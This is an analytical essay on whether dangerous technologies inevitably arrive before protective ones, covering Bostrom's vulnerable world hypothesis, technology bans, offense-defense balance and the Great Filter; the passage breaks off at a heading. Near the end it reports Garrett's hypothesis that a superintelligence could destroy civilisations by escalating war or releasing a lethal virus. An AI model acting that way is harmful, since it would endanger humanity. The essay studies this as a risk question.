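Waiting can't refute the claim that a capability will eventually be reached, but it can make the claim less probable. Suppose we think it equally likely that nobody will ever clone a human and that human cloning has a 1 per cent chance of arriving each year. Thirty years without a clone would raise the probability of "never" from 50 to about 57 per cent, and 300 years would raise it to about 95 per cent. But if the alternative were a yearly chance of 0.01 per cent, 300 years would raise it only to about 51 per cent. A long wait is therefore evidence against the claim that a capability will arrive within some period, but it hardly counts against a claim that doesn't specify a pace.

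Barnett and colleagues are therefore right that we can learn little from one generation without human cloning. But the same record gives equally little support to their confidence that people will eventually develop it.

Some finite evidence would be more decisive than waiting. For example, a mathematician might prove that finding a certain device would take more computation than the reachable universe can supply. If the device were possible and important, this proof would show that the conjecture is false.

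### Technologies that people have held back

Grace objects to the idea that technology follows an inevitable path. She lists valuable technologies, including geoengineering, genetically modified food and human cloning, where concerns about safety or ethics appear to have drastically slowed research or uptake. She writes that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

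The research group AI Impacts collects such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The group looks for situations where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall mainly on others. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates for the three cases the group has investigated.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Earliest date given |
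|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | 1974 |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | 1964 |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | 1974 |

These are large temptations, but only geoengineering comes close to a counterexample. Engineers know how to build nuclear power stations and doctors know how to infect volunteers, so those capabilities exist, though people have declined to use them. Opposition to geoengineering has inhibited the experiments needed before anyone could use it, so the capability itself may be missing. Even so, the conjecture is only that capabilities will be reached eventually, and half a century is short by that standard.

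Maas gives many more examples. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological "death dust" weapons. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it never went beyond the design stage. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began ended without a bomb. Maas wrote on an online forum that his whole survey covers about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more analysis.

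Cases of single states giving up a technology are weak evidence against the conjecture, because a capability is reached once anyone develops it. If 30 states each independently had a 90 per cent chance of giving up a weapon, the chance that all of them would do so is only about 4 per cent. Treaties can improve those odds by making each state's decision depend on the others'.

In other cases, the delay ended. Weavers worked for some five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, and Japan's Tokugawa shoguns banned firearms for 250 years. We could recognize the flying shuttle as late only after somebody invented it. A simple device that has been possible for just as long, but that nobody ever thinks of, will never appear on a list of delays, so such a list can't show that delays always end. Maas likewise warns that people overlook technologies that nobody built.

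It can also be hard to tell whether a technology was abandoned out of restraint or because it was too difficult. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 convention prohibited hostile modification of the environment. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, write that the convention seems to have curtailed further research. Sandberg also counts it among the more successful bans, but adds that the technology was limited and unreliable. If nobody could have made the technology work, the convention deserves less credit for stopping it.

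Sandberg concludes that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight. If Bostrom is right that general progress makes neglected routes easy, that progress also moves technologies beyond governments' control. Sandberg expects that if the conjecture is even approximately true, somebody will eventually develop cheap, deadly technologies, and considers this a good reason to try to prevent the conjecture from coming true.

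### Lock-in

A permanent ban would probably need a permanent enforcer. Bostrom describes how a very stable political system, supported by much stronger surveillance and control of the population, might deliberately preserve the status quo and hold technology at a plateau.

If the system ends all research, the conjecture survives, because its condition that efforts continue isn't met. But a regime that encouraged medicine and astronomy while permanently suppressing one important weapon would be a counterexample. Bostrom's argument from general progress is weaker against such a regime than against neglect, because the research that makes the weapon easier to build may also make builders easier to catch. It is unclear whether any government could keep this up for millions of years, and the shoguns' 250-year ban is weak evidence that one could.

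Researchers on existential risk often fear that humanity will become locked into a bad future. Cremer and Kemp see an irony here, arguing that humanity is already locked in if nobody can prevent the development of dangerous technologies.

### The charge of determinism

More broadly, Cremer and Kemp argue that the dominant approach to existential risk relies on technological determinism. They use the term for the view that technology advances almost by itself and people can't stop it, not for the thesis that technology shapes society. They cite as examples Bostrom's conjecture and "military-economic adaptationism", the view that competition all but guarantees that someone will build any technology that gives a strong strategic advantage. In their view, such assumptions lead researchers to dismiss bans and moratoriums, and to study dangerous inventions instead of the political and economic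 forces behind them.

Cremer and Kemp draw part of their evidence from the early industrial revolution. They write that water mills were then more reliable and efficient than coal-fired steam engines, but capitalists adopted steam because they could put the engines in towns, where many people were desperate for work. If so, social conditions helped determine which technology was adopted. But water and steam both provided mechanical power, so the example is evidence against a single path of development, not against the conjecture that every important capability will be reached.

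Bostrom had already rejected strong determinism in 2009, when he accepted that there might be "important bifurcation points" where history could go either way and lead to quite different technological systems. This answers the charge that he believes in only one path, but not Cremer and Kemp's complaint about bans, because every branch on which research continues would still lead to the same important capabilities, including the dangerous ones. He also says that someone might find the conjecture plausible without thinking it strictly true, and could then look for exceptions, which could include a lasting ban on one weapon.

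The conjecture also doesn't imply that bans are useless. It would still be true if a ban delayed a weapon by a thousand years, and that delay might matter a great deal to the forty generations who lived during it. Grace suspects that people worried about AI make this mistake when they treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. Nor does the conjecture explain why differential technological development, which speeds up some technologies and slows others, should be easier than an outright ban, a question Cremer and Kemp raise.

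They also suggest a possible motive. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. Someone who believes this has a reason to want technological development to continue, and perhaps to conclude that restraint is impractical. That is a good reason to examine the conclusion carefully, but it isn't evidence that the conclusion is false.

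### A common endpoint and a common order

Completion and a fixed order are logically independent. Consider four capabilities, any of which may never arrive, and ignore ties between those that do. There are 65 possible histories:

- 24 in which all four arrive
- 24 in which exactly three arrive
- 12 in which exactly two arrive
- 4 in which only one arrives
- 1 in which none arrives

If all four must eventually arrive, 24 histories remain, one for each possible order. If instead each capability requires the one before it, as on Heilbroner's single avenue, development can stop after none, one, two, three or all four, so five histories remain. Both assumptions together leave only the history in which all four arrive in the required order.

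Completion means that a weapon and the shield against it will both be developed if research continues, but the shield could come first. If the order is fixed with the weapon first, the shield can't come first, but a civilisation could still build the weapon and never develop the shield.

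## Dangerous capabilities reached before protective ones

A civilisation that develops a dangerous capability before the protection against it is in danger until that protection exists. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the best-known claim about this period, and it is much stronger than the claim that dangerous capabilities come first.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are moderately harmful or a mixed blessing, and black ones by default destroy the civilisation that draws them. Inventors can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

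"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" uses "easy nukes" as an example of a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. In this imagined history, Szilard discovers in 1933 how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He wants to keep this secret, but he can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the American government closes the physics departments, the dismissed physicists will wonder what it is hiding, and some will work it out. Scientists in other countries will make the discovery for themselves. After a few explosions, governments might have enough support to confiscate glass and batteries, but by then some people would have hidden theirs.

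In the better of Bostrom's two endings, the survivors abandon the cities and live under strict surveillance, without electricity or glass. In the worse one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb. The danger returns when their descendants relearn how to make sheet glass and generators.

Much of the damage in this story occurs because the bomb is cheap to build as soon as it is discovered, while secrecy, confiscation and policing take time to organise.

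### The exact hypothesis

The informal version of the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. The precise version is that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom gives that condition three features:

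- States can't watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many want money, power or status, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

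The threshold for devastation is again 15 per cent of humanity dead, or world GDP down by more than half for over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity. The Great Depression reduced world output by 15 per cent or less, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when people should accept drastic surveillance or world government, and he thinks preventing a nuclear holocaust would justify such measures even if some people would survive it.

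He calls whether the hypothesis is true "an open question", though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

The hypothesis contains an ordering claim, because devastation can become extremely likely only if a dangerous capability arrives while both protection and governance are inadequate. Let D be the dangerous capability, P protection that is good and cheap enough to prevent devastation, and G governance strong enough to prevent it. The vulnerability window opens at T(D) and closes when either P or G arrives:

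length of window = min[T(P), T(G)] − T(D)

If the result is zero or negative, no window opens. A window can also close because people lose the dangerous capability, although Bostrom notes that stockpiled bombs could outlast the ability to make new ones.

### Four versions of "danger first"

People who say that danger comes before protection could mean any of these claims:

1. Some window exists.
2. The window lasts long enough to make devastation extremely likely.
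3. No feasible change in the order of development would close the window.
4. Protection is impossible, so T(P) is infinite.

The vulnerable world hypothesis requires the second claim, assuming governance stays weak. The first claim is much weaker, since a one-week gap between the danger and the protection would satisfy it. The fourth implies the third, because no change of order can put protection first if nobody can ever build it. Neither implies the second, since a gap that nobody can close may involve very little danger.

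The second claim doesn't imply the third either. People might be able to develop the shield first and still fail to do so. The hypothesis predicts that they won't close the window in time, which is compatible with their being able to.

How likely devastation is depends on the length of the window and on the hazard rate, which is the chance of devastation per year for a civilisation that has so far escaped it. If the rate h is constant, the probability of devastation within t years is:

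1 − e^(−ht)

| Hazard rate | 10-year window | 100-year window | 300-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 2% a year | 18% | 86% | 99.8% |
| 20% a year | 86% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the risk of destruction is 2 per cent a year, a civilisation will probably survive a ten-year gap between a dangerous capability and the protective one, but almost certainly won't survive a gap of 300 years. The danger comes first in both cases, so that order alone doesn't imply the hypothesis. The definition doesn't quantify "extremely likely". If it means 95 per cent, the annual risk multiplied by the gap in years has to reach about 3, which takes 150 years at 2 per cent or 15 years at 20 per cent.

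The rate may also change. If it starts at 2 per cent a year and doubles every ten years, perhaps because the weapon gets cheaper, the chance of devastation within 30 years is 87 per cent, compared with 45 per cent at a constant rate. If it halves every ten years instead, the chance that devastation ever happens is only 25 per cent, even if protection is impossible and the window never closes.

Bostrom remarks that shifting the arrival of a dangerous technology by one month could matter if the technology poses a significant risk every month until defences arrive. If the risk of a catastrophe is 2 per cent a year, an extra month adds about 0.17 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill 15 per cent of 8 billion people, that added risk amounts to about 2 million expected deaths.

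### What makes a window dangerous

A weapon produces a high hazard rate if it is destructive and easy to make. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion people, that would be over 8,000, and a few hundred of them could devastate civilisation if each destroyed a city.

A more destructive weapon can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape, and Bostrom doubts that this would count as a vulnerability. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. If that means a better than even chance of devastation within three years, the rate is at least 23 per cent a year.

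Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who would use such a weapon would reduce the risk of devastation by only 5 to 10 per cent. He is unsure, over several orders of magnitude, how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation, and he suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing users then prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one, a range of log₁₀(2), or about 0.3, of an order of magnitude. If the uncertainty spans three to six orders, that range is 5 to 10 per cent of it, which matches his estimate.

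Weapons that only states can make can create a dangerous window if whoever strikes first gains a decisive advantage. There may have been such a window during the Cold War. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949, but many nuclear strategists believe that the rivalry became stable only in the mid-1960s, once each side could be reasonably sure of hitting back after an attack. If the risk of devastation is 2 per cent a year, a 15-year window carries a 26 per cent risk. The window may have reopened later. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said that the United States could at one time locate every Soviet submarine, including those whose missiles were supposed to survive a first strike.

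Sometimes the first use of a technology could itself be the catastrophe. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute. If a similar mistake had caused scientists to overlook a process that ignites the atmosphere, the first atomic test would have killed everyone. In such cases all the risk comes at the first use, so a protective technology that arrives afterward is no help, however short the delay.

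The danger may not come from any single technology. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that even a proof that no black ball exists would leave the precise hypothesis standing, because an accumulation of white and grey balls could make civilisation fragile. A farm once depended on a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals. A modern farm depends on satellites, chip factories and remote servers. If a system needs all of its N components, and component i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the probability that the system fails is:

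1 − ∏(1 − Fᵢ)

If each component has a 1 per cent chance of failing and any one failure stops the system, a system of three components fails about 3 per cent of the time and a system of 100 about 63 per cent. Manheim admits that real systems are more complicated and that engineers have designed computer networks to survive such failures. His argument assumes that new technology in at least one critical system keeps favouring efficiency over resilience, and he accepts that the hypothesis fails if this is wrong. His claim about order is that dependence grows before people build enough backups, so it doesn't involve a weapon or a defence against one.

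Governments can close some windows without a protective technology, as when the Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But Bostrom doubts that governments can wait for a danger to become clear and then respond. A worldwide surveillance system would take many years to build, while a published laboratory result might give only hours or days of warning. If people start building protection only after the danger appears, the window will last at least until they finish.

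### Whether the hypothesis is true by definition

Besides "sufficiently", the hypothesis contains another vague term, "continues". Ćirković calls the condition that "technological development continues" intrinsically ambiguous, and says that the hypothesis is therefore invalid in the strict sense. Suppose a civilisation keeps inventing in every field except one, which it avoids because it expects a black ball there. It stays in the semi-anarchic condition and suffers no devastation. If its technological development counts as continuing, it is a counterexample to the hypothesis. If "continues" means that people go on inventing whatever they can, the civilisation doesn't meet the condition and so isn't a counterexample.

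The best reply is to adopt the second reading openly. It fits Bostrom's discussion, which lists restricting technological development as a separate way to make a vulnerable world safe. The hypothesis is still substantive on this reading, because unrestricted invention would be harmless in a universe where no cheap technology is very destructive. But the hypothesis then gives no reason to prefer surveillance to avoiding the dangerous field, and Ćirković's map of technologies is meant to make avoiding it possible. A defender of Bostrom could answer that keeping every laboratory in the world out of a field might require the same policing and governance.

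Another objection is that the definitions rule out every remedy except surveillance in advance. Bostrom calls the easy-nukes kind of danger a type-1 vulnerability, which he defines as a technology so destructive and easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Suppose a critic says that cheap vaccines or good masks could protect people from an engineered virus, so nobody needs mass surveillance. A defender can reply that if vaccines or masks could do that, devastation was never extremely likely and the virus wasn't a type-1 vulnerability.

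The critic is partly right. It is trivial that while a type-1 vulnerability lasts, devastation stays extremely likely unless the world leaves the semi-anarchic condition. But it doesn't follow from the definition that any such technology exists, or that the vulnerability would last for any particular length of time. Affordable protection would end it, so a vaccine developed after the virus could do so, and one already in wide use might prevent the vulnerability altogether. By definition, the world would also leave the semi-anarchic condition without surveillance if nobody wanted to destroy civilisation, however hard that would be to achieve.

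Whether surveillance would work is also a question of fact. Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and calculates that it would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. He acknowledges that such a system could help despots. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the people who would destroy civilisation. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. A novel is weak evidence, but if he is right, oppressive surveillance would increase the number of people it is meant to catch.

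In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) considers what the alternative to a vulnerable world is. His Friendly World Hypothesis is that people are extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. He chose not to define it as the negation of Bostrom's hypothesis because he wanted a position that was interesting in itself, with a continuum between the two.

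"Not vulnerable" would be a poor definition of "friendly". If the most dangerous capabilities carry a 60 per cent chance of devastation, then devastation is not extremely likely and the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, but hardly anyone would call that world friendly. The definition would also make "The world is either vulnerable or friendly" a tautology. On Nielsen's definition, that claim is substantive and could well be false.

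The plain negation leaves nothing out, an advantage that Nielsen considers minor but that matters to anyone assigning probabilities. Someone who gives 20 per cent to a vulnerable world and 30 per cent to a friendly one, in his sense, still has to account for the remaining 50 per cent. His wording also replaces devastation with the end of civilisation, so a world where wars repeatedly killed a fifth of humanity but nothing could end civilisation might be both vulnerable and friendly. Using the same threshold in both definitions would prevent this.

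Nielsen also doubts that anyone can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way. If someone invented a cheap technology that immediately killed everyone, this would count against the idea that the world is friendly, but it wouldn't prove that the outcome had been nearly inevitable. So a claim can be substantive even if nobody can expect to test it properly.

### Whether destruction comes first because it is easier

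The usual argument that dangerous capabilities come first is that destruction is easier than protection. This assumes that easier capabilities arrive earlier, which the example of Babbage's calculator gives us reason to doubt. The argument also depends on what "easier" means. *offense defense balance* (2025) quotes a definition from the study of war that compares the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. That ratio describes two armies that already exist, so we can't use it to determine whose weapons came first.

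The cost of a capability can also fall enormously after it is first achieved. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost more than $20 billion (all figures are in 2023 dollars). Nielsen estimates that a B83 thermonuclear bomb costs about $8,000 per kilotonne of explosive energy, and that one kilotonne of energy would cost about $50,000 as electricity.

Nuclear weapons are the best case for the argument. More than 80 years after the first test, no country can reliably stop a large missile attack, and Bostrom thinks adequate protection may never be possible. People also used fire long before they had fire brigades and fire-retardant materials. But a fire could destroy only one city or forest at a time, so fire never devastated civilisation during that long gap.

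Poison gas is a less clear case because protection existed before the weapon but reached the trenches after it. When the German army released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, the opposing soldiers had no gas masks, although miners and firefighters had used respirators for decades. The British army issued simple gas helmets within months, so the period without protection was short.

With smallpox, protection came first. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, and scientists learned to build a closely related virus from manufactured DNA only in the 2010s. If someone built smallpox itself, a vaccine would already exist. But most people born since 1980 have never had it, because countries stopped giving it routinely once the disease was gone. Having the vaccine first therefore protects people only if governments can distribute it quickly.

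A list of past weapons tends to exaggerate how often dangerous capabilities come before protective ones. Nielsen points out that whether a molecule can cause a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can already make antibodies against it. A pathogen that everyone is immune to is useless as a weapon, so nobody lists it as one. Such lists thus omit many cases where protection came first.

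The same capability can also be protective in one situation and dangerous in another. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that technologies have no intrinsic balance between attack and defence, and that anti-ballistic missiles can be very destabilising. If a country can shoot down the few missiles its enemy would have left after a surprise attack, it has more reason to attack. Conversely, strategists credit nuclear missiles on submarines with making a first strike less attractive.

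A dangerous period can occur even when neither side's technology comes first. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* uses simple models of invasions and cyberattacks in which both sides invest more over time. In both models, further investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. An article in War on the Rocks explains the result for software. Better searching at first helps attackers find flaws that defenders have missed, but defenders eventually find and fix every flaw.

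A small calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other. Attackers can use only the flaws that they find and the defenders miss, so the average number they can use is:

100 × p × (1 − p)

The danger is 9 when p is 0.1, rises to 25 when p is 0.5, and falls back to 9 when p is 0.9. When p reaches 1, attackers have nothing left to use. The danger rises before it falls even though both sides have equally good tools at every point.

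### What past survival is worth

Civilisation's survival so far is some evidence about how dangerous its existing technologies are. Suppose that in 1949 someone thought the annual risk of nuclear weapons destroying civilisation was equally likely to be 2 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The chance of surviving the 77 years to 2026 is 21 per cent at the higher rate and 93 per cent at the lower one. Survival therefore reduces the probability of the higher rate from 50 to about 19 per cent.

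Near misses are evidence in the other direction. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on a record of such incidents, that the superpowers had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war. A 50 per cent chance of war, spread evenly over the 42 years from 1949 to 1991, is about 1.65 per cent a year. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. But the scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the probability of nuclear war has always been very low. Ćirković remarks that luck is notoriously difficult to prove, and we can't tell from one surviving civilisation how many others would have been less lucky.

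The long-run record of deaths in war is less useful. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies to Maxwell Tabarrok, who took the lack of a clear trend in these deaths as a sign of stability. The post grants that this is an interesting kind of stability, but objects that deaths don't measure the balance between attack and defence. Two countries that could destroy each other may deter each other for decades without any deaths.

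The historical record is also biased by survivorship, because nobody would be left to study a war that had killed everyone. This bias is much smaller for devastation as Bostrom defines it. An event that killed 15 per cent of humanity would leave 85 per cent to record it, so the absence of such an event from modern history is real evidence.

But our survival is much weaker evidence about inventions nobody has made yet. Nielsen considers the argument that if a very easy way to destroy the world existed, it would already have happened by chance. People have used this argument against ice-nine, a fictional form of ice that freezes any water it touches. He replies that molecules fall into arrangements at random in nature, and that billions of years are enough for only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. A person who understands water could search directly for any dangerous arrangements.

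To illustrate this, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains thinly coated in oxide. Fires don't ordinarily occur there. But a chemist who produced a little oxygen and an intense spark could ignite the sand, and since magnesium burns even in carbon dioxide, the fire might spread across the planet. Nielsen has done only basic checks of the chemistry. If it is right, the inhabitants would have had no fires until somebody learned how to make one.

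Even if past inventions were a fair sample of future ones, the urn could still be dangerous. Suppose that any share of black balls is equally likely at the start and that the draws are independent. After n harmless draws, the chance that the next m are all harmless is:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 1,000 harmless inventions, the chance that the next one is a black ball is only 1 in 1,002. But the hypothesis concerns all future draws, and the chance of at least one black ball in the next 1,000 is about one half. Real inventions aren't independent, however. Later ones may be more powerful than earlier ones, which would make the record less reassuring. But a vaccine already in use can turn a virus that would have been a black ball into a grey one.

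## Catastrophe before space settlement or lasting safety

Every invention in the historical record comes from one planet. Astronomers have searched for signs of civilisations elsewhere for more than sixty years and found none. Some writers take this as evidence that civilisations destroy themselves before they can spread. If they are right, the claim that most civilisations can ruin themselves before they can settle other stars is true but far too weak, because civilisations actually do so.

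### The Great Filter

The economist Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, argues from four premises:

1. Living things spread into whatever places they can use. If travel between stars is possible, some members of a technological civilisation will eventually try it, even if most prefer to stay at home.
2. Such travel seems feasible, though not yet for us.
3. Settlers would change the places they reached enough for us to notice, for instance by surrounding a star with solar collectors.
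4. We see nothing of the kind, either nearby or in other galaxies.

Robin Hanson concludes that none of the billion trillion stars in our past universe has produced a civilisation that spread widely. At least one step between dead matter and such a civilisation must therefore be extremely improbable, which he calls the Great Filter. His list of nine steps runs from the right kind of star system, through single cells, sex and animals with big brains, to our own stage and then a "colonization explosion". The easier the steps up to our stage were, the more of the filter must lie ahead of us.

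"Great Filter" is only a name for whatever makes visible civilisations so rare, so its existence follows from the premises. The claim that it lies ahead of us is substantive, and evidence could bear on it. In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) hopes that Mars turns out to be sterile, because life that had arisen there independently would suggest that life starts easily and that more of the filter lies in later steps.

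Bostrom also explains why temporary setbacks can't be the filter. Self-replicating probes travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light could reach every planet in the galaxy in about 20 million years, and some planets are billions of years older than Earth. A civilisation on one of those planets could have collapsed a thousand times and still have reached us long ago. Asteroid strikes are poor candidates too, because some civilisations would be lucky enough to escape them. He thinks the most likely late filter is a technology that virtually all sufficiently advanced civilisations discover and that almost always leads to existential disaster.

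The second of those conditions contains an ordering claim. A civilisation that discovered the technology after settling a thousand stars would probably lose only some of its worlds. The technology must therefore arrive and do its damage before the civilisation has spread.

*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) suggests a reason why we see no alien civilisations that doesn't involve a fatal technology. Civilisations may be unable to sustain exponential growth, in which case we may see none only because rapid expansion fails. But a civilisation that spread at a thousandth of the speed of light would still cross the galaxy in about 100 million years, so this explanation works only if almost no civilisation manages even slow expansion.

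### How strong the order must be

Suppose a million civilisations reach our stage, and the fatal technology comes first and destroys 99.9 per cent of them. About 1,000 still escape, and any one of them could fill the galaxy. Even if it destroys 99.9999 per cent, one escapes on average. For a better than even chance that none escape, each civilisation's chance of escaping must be below about 0.7 in a million.

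Hanson thinks it possible, though unlikely, that only one in a million worlds at our stage gets past the risk of nuclear war or ecological disaster. He points out that even this would leave most of the filter unexplained, because with a billion trillion stars the filter has to cover 21 powers of ten, and a one-in-a-million chance covers six.

A late filter could be very bad for us even if it were far too weak to explain the silence. In *Beware future filters*, Hanson (2010) uses a figure of 10²⁰ stars, so a tenth of the filter, measured in powers of ten, is a factor of 100. He calculates that if even that much lies ahead, our chance of starting a visible expansion is less than 1 per cent. Earlier steps would still account for nearly all of the silence.

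It is hard to see how one discovery could come before another so reliably. In a model with constant yearly rates, settlement comes first in fewer than one civilisation in a million only if the fatal technology's rate is about a million times higher. If the fatal technology's rate were 5 per cent a year, settlement's would be about one in 20 million a year.

The order is more believable if settlement requires several stages. Suppose it has six successive stages, each with a yearly rate one ninth of the fatal technology's. Each stage, once begun, then has a one-in-ten chance of finishing before the fatal technology arrives, so settlement comes first with probability 1/10⁶. If the fatal technology takes 100 years on average, settlement takes an average of 5,400 years, which isn't absurd.

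However, this calculation gives every civilisation the same odds. Suppose one in a thousand lives on a planet with weak gravity and a habitable neighbour, and each of these has a 1 per cent chance of settling space before a catastrophe. Out of a million civilisations, 1,000 would have these advantages, and ten of those would settle in time. The strength of a late filter therefore depends on exceptional civilisations, and we know even less about them than about typical ones.

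The technology also has to destroy a civilisation before space settlement can protect it. Sotos models how long civilisations last in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017). If a million actors could each end civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in a given year, the total risk is about 0.1 per cent a year. At that rate, half of all civilisations are gone after 700 years, and only one in 10²⁴ is left after 56,000 years.

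That would be strong enough to explain the silence only if civilisations remained exposed to the danger without finding protection for tens of thousands of years. At the same rate, it takes about 13,800 years to reduce a million civilisations to one. If settlement followed the weapon by 1,000 years, about 37 per cent of civilisations would survive to attempt it.

### Whether silence points to a late filter

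All this assumes that many civilisations reach our stage, but perhaps hardly any do. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the silence seems puzzling mainly because people multiply single best guesses for quantities they hardly know.

Their toy example multiplies nine factors, each of which could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to its average of 0.1 gives one civilisation per billion stars, or about 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance that such a galaxy is empty is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range, about 21 per cent of the simulated galaxies are empty. Several factors can easily be low at once, and a calculation that uses only the average of each leaves out this possibility.

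The real uncertainty is much larger, especially about how often life begins. Using their own ranges for all the factors, Sandberg and colleagues find an average of 27 million detectable civilisations in the galaxy but a median of only 0.32. Before considering the silence, they put the chance that we are alone at 52 per cent for the galaxy and 38 per cent for the observable universe. Taking the silence into account raises the first figure to between 53 and 99.6 per cent and the second to between 39 and 85 per cent, depending on which observations they include. Their ranges for the factors are partly their own judgement, but even if every factor except how often life begins takes its most optimistic published value, there is still a 41 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy.

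This limits what we can infer about our future from the silence. Suppose a late filter would make silence certain, and without one there is a 38 per cent chance of silence because we are alone anyway. Observing silence then multiplies the odds of a late filter by 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Someone who initially gave a late filter a 1 per cent chance should raise that to about 2.6 per cent. If the chance of being alone were one in a thousand, the same observation would multiply the odds by 1,000.

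Sandberg and colleagues likewise conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct, and mainly suggests that life is rare. They say it would be stronger evidence if scientists narrowed their uncertainty about the early steps to less than seven powers of ten. Finding life that arose independently on Mars might narrow it much of the way, which is why Bostrom would be sorry if we found any.

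The early appearance of life on Earth is much weaker evidence that life starts easily. Hanson imagines someone with an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, where the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where the person succeeds, the three hardest locks take about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours on average, so the time spent on a hard lock doesn't show how hard it was. Similarly, observers exist only on planets where every necessary step happened in time, so the start of life could be extremely unlikely even if it took only a few hundred million years on Earth.

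### AI before settlement on other planets

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the astronomer Garrett (2024) proposes AI as the fatal technology. He thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement on other planets may take many decades or centuries. Progress in AI depends mainly on computation and data, while space travel is limited by energy, materials and a harsh environment. He expects the same gap in all emerging technical civilisations. Before they settle other planets, AI might destroy them by escalating a war, or a superintelligence might release a lethal virus.

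Garrett infers that civilisations send out radio signals for only 100 to 200 years. He multiplies this lifetime by optimistic estimates of how often civilisations arise, about one every 100 years in our galaxy, and gets one or two civilisations at any time. Current radio searches would probably miss so few.

The same numbers create a problem for his filter. At one new civilisation every 100 years, 50 million would have arisen over the last five billion years. If one in a million reached other stars, 50 would have done so, most of them with ample time to cross the galaxy. If civilisations are short-lived, that can explain why nobody is transmitting now, but it explains the absence of settlers only if practically no civilisation reaches other stars before it dies out.

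Even the average lifetime of 200 years depends on very few civilisations lasting much longer. If 99.9 per cent of civilisations last 200 years and the rest last ten million years, the average is about 10,200 years, and the galaxy should contain about 100 civilisations at once.

Garrett's evidence for the order comes from one planet, which has neither superintelligence nor space settlements. The harshness of space gives him a better reason to generalise, because it applies everywhere. But planets differ in gravity and in how close their habitable neighbours are, and civilisations may differ in how much they want computers. Garrett also expects AI to be a key tool for reaching other planets. If some kind of AI were a prerequisite, it would come before settlement in every civilisation that settled space, but settlement might follow quickly.

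### Why an expanding AI would be visible

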